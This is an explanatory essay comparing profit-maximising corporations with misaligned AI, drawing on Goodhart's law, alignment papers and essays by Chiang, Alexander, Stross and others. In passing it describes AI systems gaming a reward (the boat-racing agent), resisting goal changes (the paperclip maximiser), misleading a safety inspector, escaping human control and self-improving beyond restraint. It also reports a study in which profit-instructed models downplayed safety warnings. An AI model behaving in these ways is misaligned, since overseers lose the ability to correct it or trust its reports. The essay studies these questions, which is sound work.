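# Profit Maximisation as a Form of Misalignment: The Comparison Between Capitalism and Misaligned AI

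## What a profit objective is and what misalignment means

People who write about artificial intelligence often compare a company that pursues profit with an AI system that has a badly chosen goal. An AI system built to raise a single number tends to sacrifice whatever that number leaves out. Managers also work to raise a number, profit, and many complaints about companies (dirty rivers, addictive products, unsafe factories) concern things that never appear in the accounts. Some writers use the comparison to criticise capitalism, and others use it to explain AI risk to readers who know more about companies than about AI. The comparison now also matters in practice, because firms tell some of the AI systems they use to make money.

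Researchers use "AI alignment" for the effort to make AI systems act as people want, and "misalignment" for failures of that effort. Whether pursuing profit counts as misalignment depends on which people the definition refers to and what they want.

### Profit, shareholders and costs that fall on others

Profit is revenue minus cost. A bakery that takes £1,000 in a day and spends £800 on flour, wages, rent and power makes a profit of £200. A profit objective is the goal of making profit as large as possible, and either the bakery's owner or an AI system that sets its prices could have one. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage. A baker who would give up £20 a day rather than sack her cousin wants profit, but she doesn't have a profit objective because she weighs profit against other things.

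Strictly speaking, only the people in a bakery want anything. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, deal with this by calling something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. That is almost never useful for a rock, but it often is for a walking robot or a business that makes a product to earn profits. This definition puts firms and AI systems in one category without implying that either has a mind.

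Shareholder primacy is the doctrine that managers should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Suppose the bakery is now a chain with outside investors, and its branch in one village loses money but is the only shop the older residents can walk to. A manager who follows shareholder primacy closes the branch, unless keeping it open would pay indirectly. The economist Milton Friedman gave the doctrine its best-known defence. How far company law requires managers to follow it is a separate question.

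An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. The bakery's vans wake the neighbours at four in the morning, but the price of the bread doesn't account for their lost sleep. Externalities can also be good. Korinek and Balwit give the example of an AI tool for scientific discovery that is worth far more to society than to its developer.

They add two points that critics of profit sometimes overlook. Reducing externalities to zero is not necessarily desirable, since a little noise from a bakery may be worth tolerating for its bread. Societies also permit some externalities on purpose. A bakery with better loaves takes customers from the bakery across the road, whose owner suffers a real loss, but most people accept this because customers gain. So the fact that a firm hurt somebody in pursuing profit does not by itself show that anything went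 wrong.

### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

In AI, an objective is what a system's designers set it to achieve, often a quantity to maximise. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for their goal. The philosopher LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task behind it. His example is crime-prediction software, which is meant to reduce crime but learns from arrest records. Those records mostly show where the police have been, so the software sends officers back to the same streets. They make more arrests there, and those arrests are used in the next round of training.

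Misspecification means giving a system an objective that leaves out or misstates part of what people want. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, describe an AI player in a boat-racing game that earned a high score without finishing the race. It went the wrong way, caught fire and rammed other boats.

The neuroscientist Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, thinks profit is a proxy in the same sense. He compares markets with other competitive systems. Publications stand in for true and relevant research in science, test scores for knowledge in schools, and profit and income for well-being in markets. He thinks society needs such measures because competition requires ranking on a single scale, and information about long-term results arrives too late to be included. But Braganza has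 to posit a goal for markets before he can say that profit misses it, and he grants that the stated goal can be seen as a mere public justification. Anyone who sees it that way will deny that profit is a proxy for anything.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. The familiar wording came later, through Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, following the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

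- Regressional: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so whatever scores highest on the proxy usually turns out somewhat worse than its score.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leads into unfamiliar conditions where the old correlation no longer holds, often with little warning.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal used to move together for some other reason, and pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was.
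- Adversarial: somebody who knows the measure games it.

But the slogan is too strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, and ask what happens to G as M becomes very large. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the goal keeps rising with the measure, even though the correlation between them falls to zero. They call this case benign. If the discrepancy takes extreme values much more often than the goal does, a very large M is mostly error. The goal may then level off below its maximum, and in one example they construct, it falls to its minimum.

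*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that a correlation between a proxy and a goal does not show that maximising one maximises the other, and that not every proxy becomes harmful when strongly optimised. Calling profit a proxy for welfare therefore settles little about whether maximising it is harmful, which depends on how far profit and welfare can diverge and how hard anyone pursues profit.

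The standard example of pursuing a single goal without limit is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI far more capable than any human whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It needs no malice to do this, because human welfare is not part of its goal.

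A maximiser is an agent that always prefers more of one quantity and gives no weight to anything else. The paperclip story is an imperfect match for profit because many people think that profit, unlike paperclips, is at least a rough measure of human welfare. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives a closer parallel, an AI that maximises smiles as a stand-in for happiness and does so by rearranging people's faces.

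### Operator alignment and social alignment

The paperclip disaster starts with a mistake by well-meaning programmers. Bostrom also worried about programmers who deliberately build an AI to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Korinek and Balwit turn this concern into a distinction between two kinds of alignment. An AI system has operator alignment (they call it "direct alignment") when it does what the person or firm running it wants, whatever the effect on others. It has social alignment when it acts in the interests of everyone it affects.

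Operator alignment requires the operator to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions. It can fail at any of these steps. Social alignment involves the same steps, but for everybody affected instead of a single operator, and these people may disagree.

In Korinek and Balwit's best example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system that succeeds in maximising engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises as a result. In one version, Mark learns of this and carries on. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of social alignment, because the system did its assigned job but harmed others. In another version, Mark is dismayed, so it is also a failure of operator alignment, because the goal he set was narrower than what he wanted. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, which differ only in what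 Mark wanted.

An AI that obeys a harmful firm is aligned with its operator but not with society. Suppose a lender tells an AI system to find customers who will pay late and run up fees, and the system finds them accurately without breaking any instruction. An engineer who makes the system follow orders more reliably makes things worse for the borrowers. Korinek and Balwit discuss a company bent on "blind profit maximization" and propose that society impose some rules directly on AI systems as well as on the firms that run them.

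Researchers use "misaligned" in both senses, sometimes about the same kind of firm. In Pinter's economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), AI agents are misaligned when they divert computing power from the productive work that a firm's owners intended, so the standard is what the owners want. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the goals of AI companies are misaligned with what the communities around them want. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), Jha, Svarc and Bagiński identify three ideals that are all called "AI alignment": AI that reliably does its task, AI that does not worsen undesirable trends in society, and AI that does not end up outside human control, optimising the world towards ends people would reject. They argue that progress on one can set back another.

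The computer scientist Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from bad results, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may avoid it by luck. He wants the target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges conduct by what was knowable at the time. This is also useful in the comparison with companies, where it is easy to find a harm first and then infer a faulty objective from it.

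### Whose values count as human values

Social alignment needs a fixed target, but people dispute what "human values" means. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines an aligned goal as one that matches widespread human preferences about AI behaviour. LaCroix doubts that such a target can guide anyone, because the more people one includes, the less they all agree on. Eventually only words like "justice" and "welfare" remain, and these are too general to serve as operating instructions. Großmann adds that values change over time and that AI systems may change them.

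Adding up preferences does not remove the difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common assumption that an AI serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. But majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no voting rule meeting a few modest conditions can avoid this sort of problem unless one person decides everything. Korinek and Balwit answer that a complete ranking is unnecessary. People who disagree about much else still agree that saving lives is good, and a system can respect the rankings they share and leave the others open.

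The working definition of human values here, following that answer, is what the people affected by a decision would endorse, including goods that have no price, such as sleep, clean air and honest dealing. The affected people include shareholders, some of whom rely on dividends for a pension. This definition will not settle whether the village bakery should close, because the villagers and the pensioners may never agree, but it does cover cases where nearly everyone would object if they knew what was going on.

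### Three claims that need different evidence

"Profit maximisation is a form of misalignment" can mean at least three things:

1. Maximising profit can diverge from what people value (the divergence claim).
2. The divergence has the same structure as misspecification in AI (the structure claim).
3. It is therefore a problem for AI safety (the safety claim).

The divergence claim is about companies and people, and it could be true in a world without computers. The evidence for or against it comes from economic theory about when prices reflect all costs, the record of firms run by people, and algorithms that companies have already deployed to raise engagement or cut costs. Hardly any economist would reject the weak form of the claim, since externalities are textbook material. Hendrycks and colleagues defend a much stronger form, arguing that even if corporations absorbed the costs they impose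 on outsiders, the economy as a whole would still roughly maximise material wealth, while people value other things as well.

The structure claim needs a conceptual argument that firms really behave like maximisers, and mathematical models whose assumptions fit both cases, because a resemblance alone does not establish it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), for instance, treats the gap between a designer's goal and the system's goal as what economists call a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates work to another whose interests differ. Economists had long applied that framework to shareholders and managers, so AI researchers took some of their mathematics from the study of companies, and this explains part of the likeness between the two fields. LaCroix, who uses the framework himself, notes that managers bring values of their own to the job, whereas an AI system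 has the objective that people programmed into it.

The inference in the safety claim needs separate support. Factory owners polluted rivers for profit long before AI was a concern, and the remedies were laws and lawsuits. To make this a matter of AI safety, one has to show that a profit objective changes what AI systems do or what their developers build. Controlled experiments can test the effect on the systems. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can write and reason) rated the same ambiguous safety warnings as less severe when instructed to maximise profitability than when not. Evidence about the developers comes from company law and the pressures of investment. People also disagree about whether an AI that faithfully serves a harmful firm is a safety failure or a political one, and no experiment will settle that.

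Someone can accept the safety claim and still believe that profit serves people well on the whole. They can worry that an AI told to maximise profit might take the instruction more literally than any human manager would, and mislead a safety inspector because it was not also told to be honest.

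## How essayists and scientists compared corporations with misaligned AI

The comparison between companies and machines with bad goals is almost as old as the electronic computer. Early versions covered organisations of every kind, including armies and government offices, and profit became the main subject only later. Some writers use the comparison to argue that fears about AI are misplaced, while others think it illustrates the danger.

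### Organisations as machines

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the comparison in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954). He was worried about letting machines make decisions. He wrote that a machine that cannot learn takes its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, where a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. He argued that a machine that can learn is no safer, because it need not decide as people would have.

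Wiener then extended his argument from metal machines to organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". He thought it mattered little that these parts were flesh and blood. His examples were bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. The argument assumes that a system which follows instructions literally does harm when people set it the wrong task, and that an organisation becomes such a system when it stops treating its members as responsible human beings. He concluded that people remain responsible for the tasks they give to either kind of machine. The argument does not depend on profit, and it does not cover every company, since an employer who lets staff refuse an order is not using them as cogs.

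In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued that corporations meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. He wrote that a corporation has goals, makes plans and spends resources on them, and that it keeps its knowledge in databases, in memos and above all in the heads of its staff. Kuipers took Apple's sacking of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as proof that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member.

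Kuipers then argued that competition favours companies that are good at accumulating wealth, that companies need never die of old age, and that they cannot feel shame or guilt. He warned that if nothing changes, people could end up in the position of chickens or dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction. He thought this outcome was avoidable, but he took it more seriously than a robot takeover, a risk he called very small. He proposed finding ways for a company to draw on the moral sense of the people inside it. He denied that companies have to put profit above everything else, and he also counted unions, churches and governments as "corporate entities".

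The textbook definition of an agent is too broad to establish that a company maximises anything. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, counts thermostats as well as corporations as agents in *If We Succeed* (2022).

### Chiang's argument that fear of AI is projection

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang turned the comparison against people who fear AI. In December 2017, Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, took up an example of Elon Musk's. An AI with the job of picking strawberries redesigns itself to work better and ends by destroying civilisation to cover the earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, Chiang wrote, so why do so many technologists believe it? His answer goes roughly like this:

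1. The strawberry AI pursues one goal, ignores the consequences, destroys its competitors and accepts no outside control.
2. Silicon Valley companies behave this way, or would like to.
3. Nothing in the idea of superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) favours this picture. One could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems.
4. So the picture comes from the people who hold it. They assume that a superintelligence would act as their own companies do.

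For the second step he cited Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Chiang also compared corporations with misaligned AI in terms of insight, his word for the ability to step back and ask whether one's current course is a good idea. He found it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human yet lack this ability, which nearly every adult has. Then he realised that corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and presses them to let the market decide what "good" means.

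He accepted that most of the fear was sincere, but did not think the threat was real. He worried far more about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. He found it ironic that people wanted to align a future AI's goals with human goals when they had done nothing to align Facebook's. He wanted companies to change how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it.

### Alexander's reply

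The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang's essay in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, and agreed with parts of it. He wrote that companies and superintelligent AIs are both non-human optimisers, as are evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and politics, which optimises for winning elections. He gave the example of Facebook, where the employees all know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A future AI could likewise understand human values and be indifferent to them.

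But he rejected the step from this likeness to the conclusion that AI is not dangerous. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, yet nobody would argue that stars are therefore the real fusion plants and that people will never build one. If anything, the existence of one thing makes it easier to believe in another that shares its mechanism.

He also thought that accusations of projection were too easy to make, since people could make them even against true beliefs. A critic could say, for example, that nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because they were living through one, in which a discovery led to a letter to President Roosevelt, then to a weapons project, and then to the destruction of two cities. He argued that Chiang had the history wrong as well. Bostrom at Oxford and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry about AI before the technology industry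 took an interest, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the billionaires did.

Alexander is right about the inference. Musk could be projecting and still be correct, because the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Chiang's description of companies also counts against his own point about insight. He describes organisations full of people who can see the harm but carry on because nothing rewards them for stopping. People who worry about superintelligence fear the same thing, a capable system whose knowledge of the harm does not change its goal.

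But Alexander's reply never deals with Chiang's third step, the question of why anyone should expect a ruthless superintelligence when one could take almost any form. When a reader raised this under the post, Alexander said he would answer such an argument if Chiang made one, and linked to a list of questions and answers he had written. Other readers gave better answers. One said that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, supposing that most of them would be safe to live with shows a lack of imagination. Another pointed out that even a superintelligence that proves theorems might want to turn people's atoms into more of its own brain. Neither remark proves that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but together they show that Chiang shouldn't have taken comfort from not knowing what form it would take. Chiang also noted that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program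 that taught itself the board game Go, were no use for physical tasks, but this is less reassuring now that AI has gone far beyond board games.

Alexander did not contest Chiang's complaint about companies, so it stands, and several of Alexander's readers thought it was the real subject of Chiang's essay. Chiang's further claim that companies are the more urgent danger is harder to defend, because it requires some estimate of how likely and how bad each danger is, and he gave none. Alexander relied on a real similarity of mechanism but warned against taking it too far, and Yudkowsky has listed many ways in which a corporation differs from a superintelligence.

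### Companies as a preview of AI

Days after Chiang's essay appeared, another science fiction writer, Charles Stross (2017), told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that artificial intelligence had existed for centuries in the form of corporations. In his talk, *Dude, you broke the future!*, he called them "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, have goals, and replace their staff much as a body replaces its cells.

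Stross's main argument borrows an idea from AI safety called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. One company makes electric cars and another sells life insurance, but both need revenue to avoid going bust or being taken over by a bigger company. He concluded that all companies share an implicit paperclip goal, which is to make money. But needing revenue is different from maximising it. Stross compared revenue to breathing, and no mammal tries to breathe as much as possible. His argument therefore also depends on a further claim, which he asserts, that companies are designed to maximise the return to shareholders. He also conceded that real companies, unlike a paperclip maximiser, have "multiple agendas", including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

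Stross's example of the car industry is better, because he treats it as part of a system. Car makers alone are not a pure maximiser, he said, but together with oil companies, road builders and insurers they begin to look like one, and car accidents kill about one and a quarter million people each year. He acknowledged that the law has made cars much safer since the 1950s, when seat belts were not standard. But regulators often come from the industries they oversee, and rules arrive late. The European Union's requirement that websites warn users about cookies (small files that can track them) took effect in 2011, when sites already had other ways of tracking people. Stross expected the law to fall even further behind faster AIs.

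Stross used companies to predict how AI would behave, though he saw little sign of human-like AI arriving soon. Readers interpreted his talk differently. Boing Boing's reviewer (2017) grouped him with Chiang, as someone who thinks technology leaders project fears about their own businesses onto computers. In a *Must-Read* note, Equitable Growth, an American economic research group, treated his account of companies as a template for thinking about future AI. The talk supports both readings. Stross called Musk's alarm "mirror-blind", but his forecast of AI's behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's psychology.

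In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) credited Stross and added that AI systems will inherit companies' objectives because companies create, own and manage them. His account of those objectives is close to Chiang's. He argued that people have given companies an overriding command to increase profit and shareholder value, and that as a result drug companies peddle opioids and food companies encourage obesity. In his view, the executives who should restrain the company can't do so because it pays them in stock options, which gives them, in machine learning terms, the same reward function as the machine they are supposed to govern. O'Reilly concluded that there is little hope of building AI that serves human flourishing unless corporate objectives change first.

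O'Reilly argued that companies pass their goals to the AI they build, which, unlike Chiang's and Stross's arguments, doesn't depend on companies resembling AI. But an AI could serve a company's goal without sharing it. A company that wants profit might build an honest assistant because customers pay for honesty, and the assistant would then have a better goal than its owner. O'Reilly's proposals don't require AI to share its maker's goals. He wanted developers to register powerful AI models and disclose how they manage them, much as public companies disclose their finances. He also wanted companies to treat profit as a means, the way a driver treats fuel, since nobody plans a trip as "a tour of gas stations".

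Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attributes the likeness to misspecified objectives. He blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers chose. He told the journalist John Thornhill, for a Financial Times column reprinted in the NZ Herald, that shareholder capitalism makes the same error. He suggested viewing the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with human components. He said people gave it the fixed objective of maximising its profit, "and it has won", because it outwitted the rest of the human race. On this view, companies demonstrate what a misaligned AI would do.

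Russell has been more guarded elsewhere. In an interview, *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, he said "some people" think AI has already taken over in the form of corporations, and called this one way of thinking about them. He also said that governments often end up serving the people who run them. According to a summary on a socialist website, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, he thought it silly in those BBC lectures to blame corporations when "we're the ones who wrote the rules".

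Russell's fossil fuel example proves less than he suggests. Oil companies did resist climate policy, but motorists and voters also wanted cheap fuel, and an industry can prosper by selling people what they want without outwitting them. His remedy for AI is also hard to apply to a company. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it was doing something wrong. A company designed this way would treat a protest as information about the public's wishes instead of as a cost. But Russell's machine defers because its only goal is to satisfy the people it serves, and a company's managers answer to shareholders. Uncertainty about the public's wishes would therefore help only if someone first changed whom the company serves.

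### Capitalism as the general case

The widest version of the claim is in *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, a post in a newsletter by Greco and Wansley. One of them wrote it, apparently in 2025, since it dates a settlement of around $7 billion by the drug maker Purdue Pharma to March of that year. The post begins with an argument in favour of markets. In 1989 an American professor travelling in the Soviet Union noticed that cars had no windscreen wipers, because thieves took them and drivers could hardly ever find replacements. Soviet planners could aim directly at what people needed, but they couldn't know how many wipers that meant. In a market nobody has to know the number, because when wipers break, drivers buy more, the price rises and manufacturers make more.

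The post then turns to OxyContin, the opioid painkiller that Purdue marketed by playing down the danger of addiction. Purdue needed doctors to prescribe the drug and pharmacies to keep supplying the same patients for years. The consulting firm McKinsey proposed that Purdue pay distributors a rebate for every patient who overdosed. The people involved didn't need to conspire, because each had a reason to sell something that customers would pay for. The system that supplies wipers so well also supplied addiction because it responds to willingness to pay, which only roughly matches human flourishing. The post concludes that AI alignment is "just a special case" of a larger alignment problem in the structure of capitalism. It warns that AI could make that problem worse by replacing employees whose consciences have sometimes held companies back.

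It is easier to defend the view that capitalism and misaligned AI are both cases of a more general problem, the pursuit of a proxy for what people value. Misaligned AI is not a special case of capitalism, because a government laboratory could build a misaligned AI in a country without markets. The Soviet example also complicates any plan to replace profit with a better goal, because the planners arguably had a better goal and still failed for lack of information that prices would have given them. The post accepts this and still prefers capitalism's alignment problem to the planners' problem of calculation.

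Two readers raised objections in replies to the post. One argued that it puts the misalignment in the wrong place. In the opioid crisis, this reader said, capitalism satisfied customers as it was designed to, but the customers' desires conflicted with their own good. The other was sympathetic to taxes and subsidies that bring profit closer to the public interest, but warned that politicians use such tools, tariffs for example, well beyond their economic justification. This reader added that a government that tried to price every externality might bring back something close to central planning.

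### Competition instead of goals

Alexander had instead blamed competition in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is the god of child sacrifice in the Bible, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem "Howl" for the cruelty of industrial civilisation. Alexander uses it for situations that everyone would like to leave but no one can leave by acting alone.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

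If *k* of the farms pollute, each polluter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. An owner who switches off her filter saves $300 and loses $1 to her own waste, so she is $299 better off whatever the others do. If every owner does this, each farm's profit falls from $700 to zero.

The owners all want profit, but their combined waste destroys it. A single company that owned the whole lake and cared only about profit would install every filter, because it would earn $700,000 a month with clean water and nothing with dirty water. The profit objective therefore can't fully explain the pollution. It could if the waste floated past the farms and harmed only a village downstream, because the single company would then remove the filters to save $300,000 a month, even without competitors.

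The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the goal is at fault, it makes sense to change what companies aim at, as O'Reilly proposes, or to hope, like Chiang, that they come to recognise the harm they do. On Alexander's lake, that would achieve little unless nearly every owner changed at once. An owner who keeps her filter running out of conscience earns $300 less than each neighbour without one, and in a harsher market she would go out of business. An enforced rule that binds all thousand farms would work even if every owner remained as greedy as before.

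They also disagree about monopoly. Chiang was most worried about Google, Facebook and Amazon because they dominated their markets. If a company's goal is the problem, dominance removes one of the few checks on it. But if the problem is competition, a dominant company has more room to behave well than a struggling one, though it may not do so. Alexander lists spare resources among the things that hold the competitive process back. Breaking up a large company could therefore help if its goal is the problem and do harm if competition is. Kuipers and Stross combine the two explanations, describing companies as pursuing wealth and saying that those that fail to do so disappear.

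In the 2014 essay, Alexander hoped for a superintelligence with human values that would be powerful enough to end competition, because he did not expect human agreements to hold it back for ever. Chiang thought that making AI friendly was a more entertaining subject than regulating industry, while Alexander thought it was the way to solve a problem that regulation could only delay.

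## Which properties corporations share with a maximising AI and which they lack

Yudkowsky's list of the differences is in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment. The entry goes through the properties that would make an advanced AI dangerous and checks whether corporations have each one, rather than asking whether corporations "are" superintelligences. Corporations have several of these properties, mostly because people do. They can plan, understand their own situation, and model people well enough to deceive them. The table covers the properties that matter most for the comparison. Its last column describes a hypothetical AI that no existing system matches.

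| Property | Company with human staff | Hypothetical maximising AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work that splits among many people | Far better than any one person | At least as good |
| Work that one mind has to do | About as good as the best employee | Could be far better than any person |
| Speed of thought | Human | Could be much faster |
| Self-improvement | Can hire and reorganise | Could rewrite its own algorithms |
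| Consistency of goal | Partial | Complete, by definition |
| Members who might refuse | Many | None, if its copies share one goal |
| Rivals of similar strength | Other firms, governments | Possibly none |
| Seeking resources and survival | Sometimes | Whenever it serves the goal |

### Ability, speed and self-improvement

Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could because the work splits into thousands of jobs. Arbital's example of a task that doesn't split is the board game Go, as played by a company the size of Microsoft in 2010. The company could pick its strongest player, but her colleagues could hardly improve on her moves, and she would lose to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against the rest of the world, whose players chose their moves together.

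A company can also ask many people for ideas and pick the best, but the gains shrink quickly. Suppose the quality of each idea is an independent draw from the same bell curve. On average, the best of 10 ideas is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it, so the last 900 people add less than the 90 before them. Real colleagues think alike, which reduces the gain further, and someone in charge has to recognise the best idea. Arbital puts corporate strategy closer to Go than to aircraft design, and adds that companies often act less cleverly than their chief executives.

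AISafety.info makes a similar point using Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind. But ten thousand average physicists together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, and no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. One reader replied that ordinary minds, organised cleverly enough, might imitate a greater one. That may be possible, but according to Arbital nobody knows how to pool people's strategic judgement in that way.

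Hiring more staff lets a company finish more work in a week, but it doesn't make a manager any faster at reading a report and reacting to it. These slow reactions give regulators, who are also slow, some chance of keeping up. Companies also do little to improve their own thinking. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. Arbital suggests that the results embarrass overconfident managers. No company can redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI might be able to improve its own algorithms and then use the improved version to find further improvements.

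### When an organisation has a goal of its own

A company could have all these abilities and still not have a goal, in which case it would make little sense to call it misaligned. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on the second in light of the first. A person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. A firm has accounts and forecasts that represent its situation, sales targets that represent what it wants, and staff who act on both. This is stricter than Korinek and Balwit's test, which requires only that it be useful to describe something as pursuing a goal. List treats that usefulness as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent.

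List thinks there is good evidence that firms are agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour with the same rational-choice models they use for individuals, and if they can't do without those models, that is a provisional reason to believe firms really are agents. The argument doesn't extend to every group; workers on strike coordinate and share an aim, but List regards the individual workers as the agents.

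A company's goals can differ from those of its managers. For example, the three directors of a bakery chain might agree to launch a new pie only if it will sell, the factory can make it safely, and the firm can afford it. Anna doubts that it will sell, Ben doubts that it is safe, and Carla doubts that the firm has the money, so all three oppose the launch. But if they vote on each question separately, each passes two to one, and the company launches a pie that none of its directors wanted. List cites mathematical results on such cases, which show that a group can hold attitudes that none of its members share.

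Not everyone accepts that this makes the company an agent. List and Pettit's *Group agency* defends the realist view that groups can be agents, and Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) argues against it. The comparison with AI can hold either way, because most writers who use it could treat the company's agency as a fiction, as long as that fiction predicts what companies do.

An agent need not be a maximiser. List counts churches, courts and universities as group agents, and he accepts that a group's members may keep disagreeing about its purpose. He also describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on "social" instead of electronic hardware. Taken literally, that makes every corporation an AI, but his examples of AI include sophisticated vending machines, so calling a corporation an AI doesn't imply much about its ability or ruthlessness.

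List says that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. Arbital denies that companies maximise anything consistently. These claims are compatible because List compares firms with people, while Arbital compares them with an ideal maximiser. An economist can assume that a firm maximises profit in order to predict its prices, without assuming that it would kill for profit.

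### Why consistency matters

A company acts through people who care about things other than profit. Suppose a firm could save £10 million by hiding a product defect, with a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined £20 million. The expected fine is £2 million, which leaves an expected gain of £8 million, so a firm that strictly maximised profit would hide the defect. But the executive who has to sign the order would gain a bonus of perhaps £50,000 and face a one-in-ten chance of prison. She refuses, so the firm forgoes the expected £8 million.

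Other executives want an easy life. Arbital notes that companies sometimes act as though they wish to survive and sometimes as though their executives are lazy in the face of competition. It also notes that even if a company profited from murdering a rival's chief executive, most of the benefit would go to the company, while the people who arranged the murder would take the legal risk.

The presence of human staff is a good reason to doubt that a company would exterminate humanity, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would make customers ill for money. Tobacco company employees were willing to sell cigarettes, and Arbital grants that these companies have at times behaved psychopathically towards outsiders. But it points out that their employees would still balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips.

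Shareholders see the same slack as a cost, and they pay managers in shares partly to reduce it. If that works, the firm comes closer to being a maximiser. Yet slack isn't always good for the public, because a firm can do great harm without pursuing anything consistently. List describes the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures and sloppiness at every level of the company.

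Companies also face rivals, governments and trading partners that are about as clever as they are and no slower. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes four stages in which a misaligned AI faces fewer and fewer such restraints. In the first, people can punish the AI. In the second, it is too strong to punish but has to compete with rivals for what people produce. In the third it has no rivals, and in the fourth it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. The paper argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. Ordinary companies belong at the first stage, because governments can fine them. A self-improving AI might pass through the stages quickly. Arbital suggests that a two-month lead over the next project could become overwhelming once the leading AI was thinking much faster than people.

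Rivals stop any one firm from taking over, but in Alexander's lake example, competition with a thousand rivals led every owner to pollute.

### Which versions of the comparison fail

Arbital makes four objections to drawing conclusions about superintelligences from corporations, but they apply only if the differences between the two matter to the question at hand.

- The noncentral fallacy is the use of a technically defensible label to carry over beliefs about typical cases. Boeing outperforms any engineer at designing aircraft, but calling it a superintelligence invites the inference that other superintelligences would be as manageable as Boeing.
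- Reference class tennis is an argument over which category AI belongs in. One side puts it with companies and the other with, say, invasive species, and neither looks closely at AI.
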